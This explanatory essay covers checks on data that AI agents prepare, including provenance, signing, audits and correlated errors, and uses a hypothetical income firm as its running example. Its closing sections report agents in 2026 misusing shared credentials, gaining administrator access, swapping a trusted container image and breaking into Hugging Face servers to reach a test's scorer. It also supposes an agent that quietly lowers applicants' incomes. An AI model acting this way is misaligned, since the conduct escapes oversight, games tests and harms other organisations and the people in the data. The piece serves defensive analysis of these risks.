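For the last two rows of the table, an investigator needs to know how the figure was produced. Provenance records describe that history. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general format for them in *PROV-DM* (2013).

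The format has three basic elements, connected by links. An entity is a thing with a history, such as the hospital's payroll file or Ana's finished record. An activity is something that happens to entities, such as Tuesday night's cleaning run. An agent is whoever or whatever bears some responsibility, and the standard explicitly includes running software. Here the links record that the cleaning run used the payroll file and generated Ana's record, that the record derives from the file, and that the cleaning program acted on behalf of the income firm, which keeps some of the responsibility.

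The standard is older than today's AI agents but fits them quite well. The firm could record that an AI agent did the cleaning run on behalf of a named engineer, and attach the agent's instructions as the "plan" it was following. If the firm switched to a twenty-four-month average and Ana's income dropped to $5,450, someone could trace the figure to the new rule, the agent that proposed it, and the person who approved it.

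However, a record in this format is only somebody's account of what happened. Two people can describe the same event in conflicting ways and both descriptions are valid, according to the documentation for prov, a Python library that implements the standard. The plan is whatever the person or program filling in the record entered. An agent that proposed the longer average to hurt agency workers would presumably not record that aim.

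It therefore matters who writes the record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that addresses this problem for software. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels of rules for turning source code into a finished program. At level 1, there is a record of how the program was built, which helps to catch mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so users can detect tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened service, to guard against tampering during the build as well.

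The income firm could apply this idea to its data. If its AI agent writes the log of its own edits, the log is only as reliable as the agent. An investigator can trust the log much more if the database records every edit automatically and the agent has no permission to change the log.

SLSA also recommends that organizations trust as few build services as possible, because checking one service thoroughly is easier than checking hundreds. This is sensible, but it creates the same trade-off that lenders face when they all buy income data from one firm.

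### The 2025 guidance

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended most of these tools in a single document, *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guide.

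Three of the ten practices in the guidance concern the tools described here. The guidance recommends that organizations use reliable sources and keep a signed, append-only ledger of where data came from. It recommends checksums and hashes to verify that data have not changed in storage or in transit. It also recommends that organizations sign the original data and that whoever revises the data sign the revision. The other seven practices cover trusted computing systems, access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques, deletion and regular risk assessments.

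The guidance describes a practical use for hashes. Some AI training datasets are lists of web addresses, some of which have lapsed. An attacker can buy the lapsed addresses and put new content there. For some datasets, $60 buys enough control to be effective, and for many, $1,000 does. If the compilers of the list include a hash for each item, anyone who downloads a changed item can detect the change and discard the item.

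The guidance is mainly about protecting AI systems from bad data, so it is less useful to a firm whose AI system might be producing the bad data. The signing rule refers to "the person who made the change", but if the income firm's agent works through an engineer's account, the ledger will name the engineer. Under the guidance, the ledger is also meant to ensure that no single party can manipulate data undetectably. A ledger can do that for past entries, but it won't reveal that a figure was false when someone entered it.

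Some of its advice on telling attacks from ordinary change could mislead. It treats gradual changes as more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be attacks. That may well be right for most attacks so far, but a patient agent could lower agency workers' incomes by a few dollars a month, and the Barclays traders made small adjustments for years.

The agencies quote a warning that provenance data attached to a file cannot by themselves show whether its content is true. They also acknowledge that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers. They suggest that suppliers certify that their data contain no "known" compromised data, which is about as much as an honest supplier could promise.

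### How widely organizations use them

The best adoption figures come from software libraries, and they are fairly low. In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included an attestation, according to PyPI (2025). More than 20% came through "trusted publishing", in which an automated build system uploads the file, so developers have no long-lived password that could be stolen.

The blog post *I audited the top 50 npm packages* reported in April 2026 that only six of the 50 most-downloaded packages had provenance, about three years after npm began to offer it. *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*, from Commit, a company that scores packages for risk, found a much higher share, about half, as its title implies. Both checked each package's latest version for attestations, so the gap probably comes from which packages they counted and when. Neither is strong evidence of the exact rate,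 but both found that many of the most popular packages lack provenance.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for data pipelines, where use is probably even lower. A software repository can set one format for everyone and check each upload, whereas a firm like Ana's delivers data in its own format to private customers who may never have asked for a signature. The figures also count only the records that producers attach, not how many users check them, and the old PyPI signatures give little reason to expect that many do.

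### The authorized processor

Suppose that a pipeline starts with source data *x*₀, and that each step *i* applies a program *f*ᵢ to the output of the step before, so that *x*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ₋₁). With signed records at every step, anyone can confirm that each step received exactly what the previous one sent, and whose key approved the result. If the firm keeps its inputs, someone can also run *f*ᵢ again and see whether it really gives *x*ᵢ. (This is harder if a language model does the step, since it may not give the same output twice.)

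Checksums, signatures and provenance records can show that data have not changed since a given step and who performed that step. They do not show that the step was correct, that the input *x*₀ was true or that *f*ᵢ was the right program. At Charles de Gaulle Airport, *x*₀ was wrong because the reading did not reflect the weather. At Equifax, the problem was in *f*ᵢ, and if the company had signed its credit scores in 2022, the incorrect scores would also have had valid signatures.

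The best-known example from software is the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020. SolarWinds makes programs that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Attackers broke into the system that built its software and, as SLSA describes it, installed an implant that added malicious behavior during each build. SolarWinds then signed the compromised software and sent it to customers as a normal update. The customers' checks passed because the update came from SolarWinds and nobody had altered it after it was signed.

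SLSA's higher levels would make such an attack harder but do not rule it out. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular JavaScript project, through the project's own release pipeline. *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, by the security company CybelAngel, reports that the malicious versions had valid SLSA provenance and calls this the first documented case on npm.

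In both attacks, outsiders first had to get into a system that others trusted. An AI agent that cleans data for the income firm already has authorized access. SLSA states that it does not address organizations that deliberately produce malicious software, a gap it shares with Biba's integrity levels. If the agent is misaligned or mistaken, the firm will sign the agent's false output along with everything else.

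### What a signed history is good for

The records are still of some use against an insider. They force an attacker to go through the pipeline. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and Commit's *npm Trusted Publishing is a column now* argues that trusted publishing closes that route. A release that arrives some other way also stands out. After a similar attack on a Python project, snarky.ca's blog post *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* pointed out that users could have noticed the missing attestation if the project had normally supplied one. Similarly, an agent that edits Ana's record directly leaves a figure that no cleaning run produced.

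An agent that does go through the pipeline leaves evidence. Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, was already using attestations when attackers compromised its Python package. The attestations did not prevent the attack, but they let responders audit the malicious activity as it happened and afterward, according to Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, written for Google's open-source security team.

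A dated history also makes the search much shorter. Suppose Ana's lender discovers in December that the income firm has been understating the pay of people paid every two weeks, and knows the figures were right in January. The firm can test the formula as it stood in the middle of the year, then in the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Nine tests are enough to find the day among 365. The log then shows which account made the change, and the provenance records list every applicant whose income passed through the new formula and every lender that received one of the resulting figures.

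If an engineer shares the account with three AI agents, the log alone doesn't show which of them made a change. Giving each agent its own account takes little effort and lets the firm trace changes to a particular agent. The prospect of being identified might discourage an employee with a career to lose, but it is much less certain to discourage an agent. Even so, once the firm has identified the agent, it can revoke the agent's permissions and review everything else it has changed.

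The records may help most with recovery. If the income firm has kept the signed payroll files, it can rerun the old formula on them and send out corrected figures, perhaps within a day. Equifax needed far longer to sort out its scores. However, the raw files contain sensitive data, and privacy rules may require the firm to delete them.

The firm also has to know that there is something to look for. Every signature will verify and every log entry will be in order, so the firm will not know until Ana or her lender compares the $5,300 with her pay slips.

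## How to check whether shared data are true

Ana's lender can find the $400 missing from her monthly income by asking for her pay slips and redoing the calculation. This combines reconciliation (comparing the record with a separate source that should agree with it) and recomputation (redoing the calculation from the raw inputs). Both take minutes for one applicant but are much harder to do for a million.

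### Recalculating and comparing

The income firm could have a second program, written by other people, recalculate every figure each night from the payroll files and list the differences. This would catch a formula that counts 24 payments instead of 26, a faulty processor, or an agent's direct edit to the master table. It would even help against the agent that proposed a twenty-four-month average to hurt staffing-agency workers. If the second program keeps the old rule, it will list Ana's drop from $5,700 to $5,450 along with everyone else's. A reviewer who notices that nearly all of these people work for staffing agencies would have reason to question the new rule.

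But recomputation misses a false payroll file, because both programs read the same files. Catching one requires a second source. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys home loans from US lenders, sets detailed rules for such checks in *D1-3-03, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Reverifications* (2025). Lenders that give a loan a full review after closing must confirm the borrower's income again and request tax transcripts from the Internal Revenue Service. A copy of the original verification is not enough, because it cannot show whether the income has changed since. If the new information differs from the old, the lender must decide again whether the loan qualifies.

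Sources seldom agree exactly, even when none has been falsified. A tax transcript covers a calendar year, for example, so Ana's might not reflect a recent raise. A lender that automates the comparison therefore has to allow some difference. If it allows 5% and its second source lists Ana's income as $5,700, it will accept any figure down to $5,415. An agent could exploit this by reporting $5,450, which passes the check but is still too low for her to get the mortgage. A tighter limit would catch the false figure but would also flag many genuine records, and a person would have to review each one.

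### Random audits

In a random audit, someone draws records by chance and checks each against an original document. If an agent has altered a share *p* of the records, the chance that *n* randomly drawn records include none of them is (1−*p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that number can be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1−*p*).

The auditor needs to check 299 records if the agent has altered 1% of the records in the table, and 2,995 if it has altered 0.1%. The size of the table hardly matters, and checking 299 records works about as well for a million applicants as for a hundred thousand.

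The formula assumes that the draw is random and that the agent cannot correct the chosen records before the auditor sees them. The firm can ensure both by publishing a hash of the whole table before an outsider picks the records. The formula also assumes that each record has a trustworthy original. If the agent can edit the firm's folder of scanned pay slips, the auditor has to ask the hospital and the staffing agency directly.

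Ordinary mistakes make an audit's results harder to interpret. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) checked 372 values in records that a language model had drafted about research papers against the papers themselves, and found 19 wrong, or 5.1%. If the income firm's records are about as accurate, an audit of 299 will find around 15 errors even if nobody has tampered with them. The direction of the errors may help distinguish tampering from ordinary mistakes. If errors in either direction are equally likely, there is only about a 2% chance that 12 or more of the 15 would understate the person's income. But an honest mistake in a formula could also produce a lopsided result.

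An agent may need to alter very few records to steer decisions. Suppose it changes 50 out of a million, all of them for applicants just under their lender's limit. A random audit would have to check about 58,000 records for a 95% chance of finding one of the 50. An auditor who suspected the right group would need far fewer checks. If that group were 5,000 agency workers close to a limit, the altered records would make up 1% of it, and fewer than 300 checks would give the same chance.

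Fannie Mae's *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires lenders to review both random and targeted selections of loans. For the random part, a lender reviews either 10% of its loans each month or a statistical sample with 95% confidence and 2% precision. For the targeted part, it selects loans with a higher risk of error or fraud. The random sample is meant to measure the lender's overall defect rate and is a weak test for rare tampering. A lender that makes 200 loans a month reviews 20 under the 10% rule. If 1% of the records are false, the sample has an 18% chance of including one.

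The sample also includes only loans that the lender made or bought. Ana's lender turned her down, so this audit would never find her missing $400.

### Small shifts in an average

Checking originals takes people's time, whereas a computer can watch an average almost for free. Suppose that applicants' monthly incomes have a standard deviation of $2,000 and that an agent takes $400 from a quarter of them. The average falls by $100, or 0.05 standard deviations. For a one-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and notices the fall 80% of the time, the number of records needed is

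*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.05)² ≈ 2,470.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.842 from the 80%. If an agent alters fewer records, the average falls less and the number rises very quickly.

| Share of records cut by $400 | Records to audit against originals | Records needed to notice the lower average |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 2,470 |
| 10% | 29 | 15,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 1.5 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 155 million |

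*The audit has a 95% chance of including an altered record. The test of the average has an 80% chance of detecting the change. Figures in the last column are rounded.*

Averages are a poor way to detect changes to a few people's records because incomes vary so much. An audit avoids this problem by comparing each person's record with their pay slip.

The calculation also assumes that the firm knows the normal average and that the agent has not altered it. If the firm has to estimate the average from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 4,950 records. The average also changes without tampering, as wages rise and lenders attract new kinds of customers. If the agent was already altering data when monitoring began, its changes are part of the baseline. A firm that resets its baseline every month could also miss an agent that lowers recorded incomes by a few dollars at a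 time.

### Asking the people in the data

The income firm could send each applicant the income figure it reports for them. Ana knows what she earns, and the agent cannot edit her pay slips at home. Suppose only 5% of applicants would spot an error and report it. If the agent has altered 50 records, the chance that at least one person complains is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, nearly as good as the audit of 58,000 records.

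But people mostly complain about errors that hurt them. If the agent raised incomes so that applicants took on loans they could not afford, few would object. Applicants also have to be able to tell whether a figure is right, as Ana can with her income but Equifax's borrowers could not with their scores. And the firm's staff have to look for patterns in the complaints. If they only correct each record and close the case, they could handle dozens of complaints without noticing that all have the same cause.

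### Separate programs with the same mistakes

A second source helps only if it is right when the first one is wrong. Ana's lender might buy another income report from a competitor that gets its data from the same payroll company. A tax transcript is more independent, but its wage figures still come from the employer. If the hospital's payroll system has her pay wrong, all three sources may show the same error.

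Writing a second program does not guarantee independence either. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority's answer, which works very well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the programs' answers with those of one they had already tested heavily.

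Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when about 126 times would be expected if they failed independently, a gap of 100 standard deviations. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at both universities made them. For instance, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, some students forgot one of the two angles at which they do.

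Knight and Leveson cautioned that their experiment covered only one small program, and that voting might still be worthwhile even if it helped less than expected in theory. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common shared mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task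 called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain probably came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. Voting could not remove a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

### AI models that check other AI models

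If the income firm uses one AI model to read pay slips, it may want another to check the results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

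Later results are similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Rearranging the formula for shared errors shows that a panel of *n* judges with average error correlation *r* is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)*r*) independent judges, or about 1.4 for these three models.

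*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that the votes of nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may have been reasonable readings.

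A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

Suppose a firm uses one model to prepare data and a second to check them, and each gets 8% of cases wrong, as Hossain and colleagues' three judges did on average. If the models' errors were independent, the checker would miss 8% of the first model's mistakes. If they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict, it would miss about 62%. Both models should make fewer mistakes reading pay slips, which is easier than judging answers, but they may well make them on the same confusing slips.

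Choosing a checker from a different model family helps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and found that checking improved results most when the checker came from another family. A strong model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents. One review by the model that had written the code and documents and one by a different model caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the best outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the advantage may have come from a better reviewer. Some of Song's records are also incomplete.

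The firm could also choose a checker that differs from the model it checks. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their text compressed together, which detects shared patterns in their writing. The pairs that differed most shared about half as much excess error as the most similar pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. However, the three leading models from different companies voted slightly more accurately than the mixed panel.

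Giving the checker different evidence probably matters more than using a different model. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes how the same model can catch its own errors if it looks up a source or recalculates a value, although it can still miss errors in claims it never examines. For Ana's record, the checker could fetch the hospital's own payroll figure and multiply it by 26 with an ordinary program, without seeing the first model's answer.

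A checker that reads only the finished record can be worse than having no checker. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tested a language model by asking it to review deliberately altered records. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed two swapped columns and two swapped sets of rows, and cited page numbers for the wrong entries. Today's models would surely catch more, but a false approval with a page number could persuade a human reviewer not to check.

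All of these studies measured unintentional mistakes. If the agent that prepares the data is steering lenders on purpose, a second copy of the same model might share its aim, and the rate of shared mistakes would not measure how likely that is.

### Repairing the damage

Suppose the income firm learns in December that its formula has been wrong since March. It can stop sending new figures within the hour. To correct the old ones, it needs the payroll files from those nine months. If it deletes payroll files after 90 days, it can recalculate only from September onward. Its backups of the master table may not help much, because every copy made since March contains wrong incomes and a copy from February lacks all later updates.

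The firm therefore has to keep raw data for longer than an error might go unnoticed, and nobody knows in advance how long that is. The Barclays traders' requests stayed secret for about seven years. Fannie Mae requires lenders to keep the documents from their repeat checks for at least three years. Longer storage costs money and leaves more private data for someone to steal.

The next job is to work out where the wrong figures went. Provenance records can list the lenders that received them, but those lenders have made further data from them, such as average incomes by district, which they have to recalculate, or a credit model, which they have to train again. Even large organizations find this kind of tracing hard. Nearly a decade after banking regulators published principles for how banks should combine and report data on their risks, only two of the 31 banks assessed in BIS's *Progress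 in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* complied with all of them. (BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.)

The income firm cannot tell which loan decisions were wrong, because each lender has its own rules. It has to send every lender the old figure, the corrected one and the dates, and each lender then has to redo its decision. For most applicants the decision will not change. The firm should send this notice as early as possible, even if its list is incomplete, so that lenders can hold back decisions on doubtful cases. Equifax's lenders waited about nine weeks to hear anything.

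Some decisions are hard to reverse even once the data are correct. If Ana's $2,240 payment was for a thirty-year loan at 6%, she was borrowing about $374,000. Suppose the lender reopens her application in December, but rates have risen to 6.25%. The payment is now $2,300, or 40.4% of her correct income of $5,700, so she fails the 40% test again. To put her back where she was, the lender would have to offer the old rate and take the loss, or the income firm would have to pay the difference.

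Errors in the other direction are worse in some ways. A borrower whose reported income was too high may already own a house that she can't afford. She will not return the money just because the lender discovered a mistake, and forcing a sale could hurt her more than the original error.

### Who pays for checking

Under Fannie Mae's rules, the lender pays any fees that employers, banks and others charge for confirming a borrower's information. So when 200 lenders share the same data, each has little reason to pay for a check.

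Suppose checking one record costs $20, so an audit of 299 records costs about $6,000. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance that someone corrupts 1% of the income firm's records, which would cost each lender $10,000. If the audit catches the corruption 95% of the time and prevents the loss, it saves one lender an average of 0.05 × 0.95 × $10,000, or $475 a year. No lender would pay $6,000 for that, but the audit saves all 200 lenders a combined $95,000 a year, almost sixteen times what it costs.

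It would be just as foolish for all 200 lenders to run the audit, since they would spend $1.2 million to save $95,000. They need only one audit, which would cost each lender about $30 if they split the bill, but every lender would prefer that the others paid. The problem is smaller if one lender is very large. A bank with half of the market would lose $1 million from the corruption, so the audit would save it $47,500 a year. It would therefore be willing to pay the whole bill, and the small lenders would get the audit for free.

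Lenders could also make better use of the checks they already do by sharing the results. If 200 lenders each review 20 records a month, they review 4,000 in total. If 0.1% of records are false, a given lender has only a 2% chance of seeing one in a month, but the group has a 98% chance of seeing at least one and should find about four. Unless the lenders share what they find, each one that sees a false record will probably treat it as a clerical error.

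Some rules weaken the incentive further. Fannie Mae's underwriting software can confirm an applicant's income from a data vendor's electronic report (*B3-2-02, DU Validation Service*, 2025). According to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, the company may then release the lender from responsibility for its income calculation and for the integrity of the vendor's data. Under certain conditions, the lender does not have to verify that income again after closing. These concessions are sensible, because the vendor's report is probably more reliable than scans from the applicant, but together they remove a check on data that many lenders share. Fannie Mae takes on more of the risk, so it has good reason to audit the vendors itself, and it sees enough loans to do it well.

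Accounting rules have moved the other way, toward closer checks of outside data. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. For fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025, it requires them to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company obtained elsewhere and gave to them, including its source and how the company handled it (PCAOB 2025). If a lender's accounts depended on the income firm's figures, the lender's auditor would have to ask about that firm, but might still examine only the file that the lender received.

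The 200 lenders would do better to write one yearly audit into their contracts and pay for it through the subscription. They should choose the auditor, since an auditor who depends on the income firm for next year's work has a reason to be lenient. They also need the right to see the results. Otherwise the firm could quietly correct the records the auditor found to be wrong and leave the lenders using the rest.

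## What AI agents have done to data and to shared systems

The AI agent inside Ana's income firm is invented, but real agents have damaged data. In 2026, some also broke into systems that many organizations share. Most of the known damage to data was accidental, and the agents that tampered on purpose were mostly trying to pass tests.

### Damage from ordinary editing

The most common danger is probably an agent that follows its instructions but makes mistakes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) with a test called DELEGATE-52. They had 19 language models repeatedly edit real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and crystal structures.

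Grading an edit usually takes someone who knows what the result should look like. The researchers avoided this by asking a model to make each edit and then reverse it. One of their documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit. The model splits it into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference from it is damage. Each document went through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

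For each field, the researchers wrote a program to compare the final document with the original. The recipe program bases 40% of the score on ingredients, 40% on steps and 20% on tips. The score falls if a model changes 200 grams of butter to 800 grams, but not if it rewrites the amount as 0.2 kilograms.

On average, the 19 models lost half of the content. The best three lost about a quarter.

| Model | Content left after 2 edits | Content left after 20 edits | Runs with a severe error |
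|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

*A severe error is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.*

For the better models, these average losses came mostly from occasional edits that ruined a large part of a document, rather than from a little damage with each edit. Most of their edits were nearly perfect. Severe errors accounted for 86% of the 19.1 points that Gemini lost but occurred in only 38% of its runs, which is about 43 points per affected run (0.86 × 19.1 / 0.38).

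A firm would therefore learn very little from a short trial. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a severe error in the first two edits, so a manager who checked those edits would usually find none. But a later audit would easily find the damage. If 43% of the income firm's records were wrong, an auditor who checked six at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one error.

The type of damage also changed as models improved. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a row count would reveal. The strongest models mostly caused silent corruption, where the content is still there but wrong.

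The models preserved Python programs and database files better than earnings statements and music notation. Seventeen of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content in Python programs. Gemini, the best model, reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

This is partly reassuring for data pipelines. An agent that edits the income firm's cleaning program is working on code, and the program then treats Ana's row the same way every night. An agent that copies figures from pay slips or reorganizes the master table directly is doing riskier work. Even with code, preserving 98% of the content may not be enough, since a program could presumably do that and still count 24 payments a year instead of 26.

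Laban and colleagues caution that the scores depend on the scale of the test. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of documents that were about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but 60% of those ten times as long. Each document also came with unrelated files, as it might in an office, and removing them raised GPT-5.4's score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Nobody checked the documents between edits. Most office workers would probably look at a document at some point in 20 rounds of editing, but a pipeline that runs overnight may also run unchecked.

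In the main test, the models had to write out whole files. When the researchers gave four OpenAI models tools to read and write files and run code, the scores fell by an average of six points, even though such tools let a model change one line and leave the rest alone. A commercial data agent may well do better, because the tools in the test were basic and the researchers had left out tasks that a short program could do by itself.

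All three of the leading models now have successors. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so today's best models probably lose much less than a quarter over 20 edits. In a longer job of 100 edits, however, GPT-5.4's score fell to 59%, and it was still losing content at the end.

The models had permission to make all of these changes, and nothing suggests they made the errors on purpose or tried to hide them. At the income firm, such errors would hurt lenders and applicants more or less at random, as Equifax's wrong date did.

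### A store that agents could write to

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can change, and the people in charge do not always know what that is, as OpenAI found out in 2026. It ran many of its research agents in environments that were supposed to be closed off from the internet and from one another. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal store of software packages, which ran on a product called Artifactory.

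According to OpenAI, many of the agents used the same credentials for the store. These were meant for fetching packages, but they also let agents leave files there without breaking into anything. On May 12, an agent that needed a protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found similar notes and began writing their own.

By late June, agents had gained administrator access to the store, this time by exploiting a flaw. A monitoring tool flagged their activity on June 27, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down. This outage prompted the first full response. OpenAI investigated, discovered the administrator access and took the store offline. It resumed testing on July 7 with a fresh copy. By then, agents had been writing to shared storage for more than seven weeks.

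One company's research environment is weak evidence of how often agents can write to live business data, but it does show that a permission can be much broader than the people who grant it think. At the income firm, the equivalent would be a login meant for looking up employers' addresses that also allowed edits.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where organizations publish AI models and datasets for others to download. Its servers also process the datasets so that visitors can preview them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into those servers.

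The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Many agents given one of these impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat.

The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and was allowed to remove confidential details. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long to read, so the researchers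 used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. They warn that its analysis was often too charitable to the agents.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a new way to exchange messages through the package store, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had turned off some of that model's usual safeguards for the test.

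The agents first found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. The break-in began in the data-processing pipeline, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An agent uploaded a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's own servers caused the damage by processing it. Biba called this kind of attack indirect sabotage, and it is a risk for any firm whose business is processing other people's files.

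According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read private datasets and internal credentials. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several parts of the system. Other attempts failed.

### Whether the agents changed public data

For organizations that download from Hugging Face, what the agents changed matters more than what they read. Three days after it cut off the agents' access, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and said that it had verified the software it publishes. Dubach's later account, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the company found no sign that the agents had written to its databases from the machines it examined. Dubach points out that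 the absence of a tampered package does not mean that the agents could not have made one.

On July 13, agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed the change for inclusion, under a label that made it look like a routine diagnostic. Hugging Face never merged or released it. Agents also copied some of the private data they had taken into public datasets on the site, but neither company reports that they altered a model or dataset that other people were relying on.

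They came closer to doing so inside OpenAI. From July 9, agents worked on replacing a trusted container image (a bundle of software that is ready to run) in OpenAI's package store with their own version, and they succeeded in storing it under the trusted name. They were trying to weaken the security of the program they had to break into. Any test that requested the image afterward could have received and run the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

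At the income firm, the equivalent would be replacing the master table with one that has the usual file name but different contents. Hashes sent separately from the table would expose the swap.

### The agents' apparent motive

Wijk and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The reasoning of 97 agents showed interest in the program that would score the test, and that of 89 showed interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning, and the researchers did not have time to check its classifications closely.

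The agents could have cheated more simply. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, and they could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to find out. They broke into another company's servers to get past the check they expected.

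None of this looks like an attempt to influence Hugging Face's users, and none of the motives the researchers list involves them. However, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. This is worrying whatever the reason, because an agent that gains access for one purpose can also use it for another.

The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal all their aims.

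### How much care the agents took

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent went ahead, citing an impossible task and "peers doing it."

A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third had found a way to send email and asked the others whether it should request access from a dataset's owner. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the third agent obeyed.

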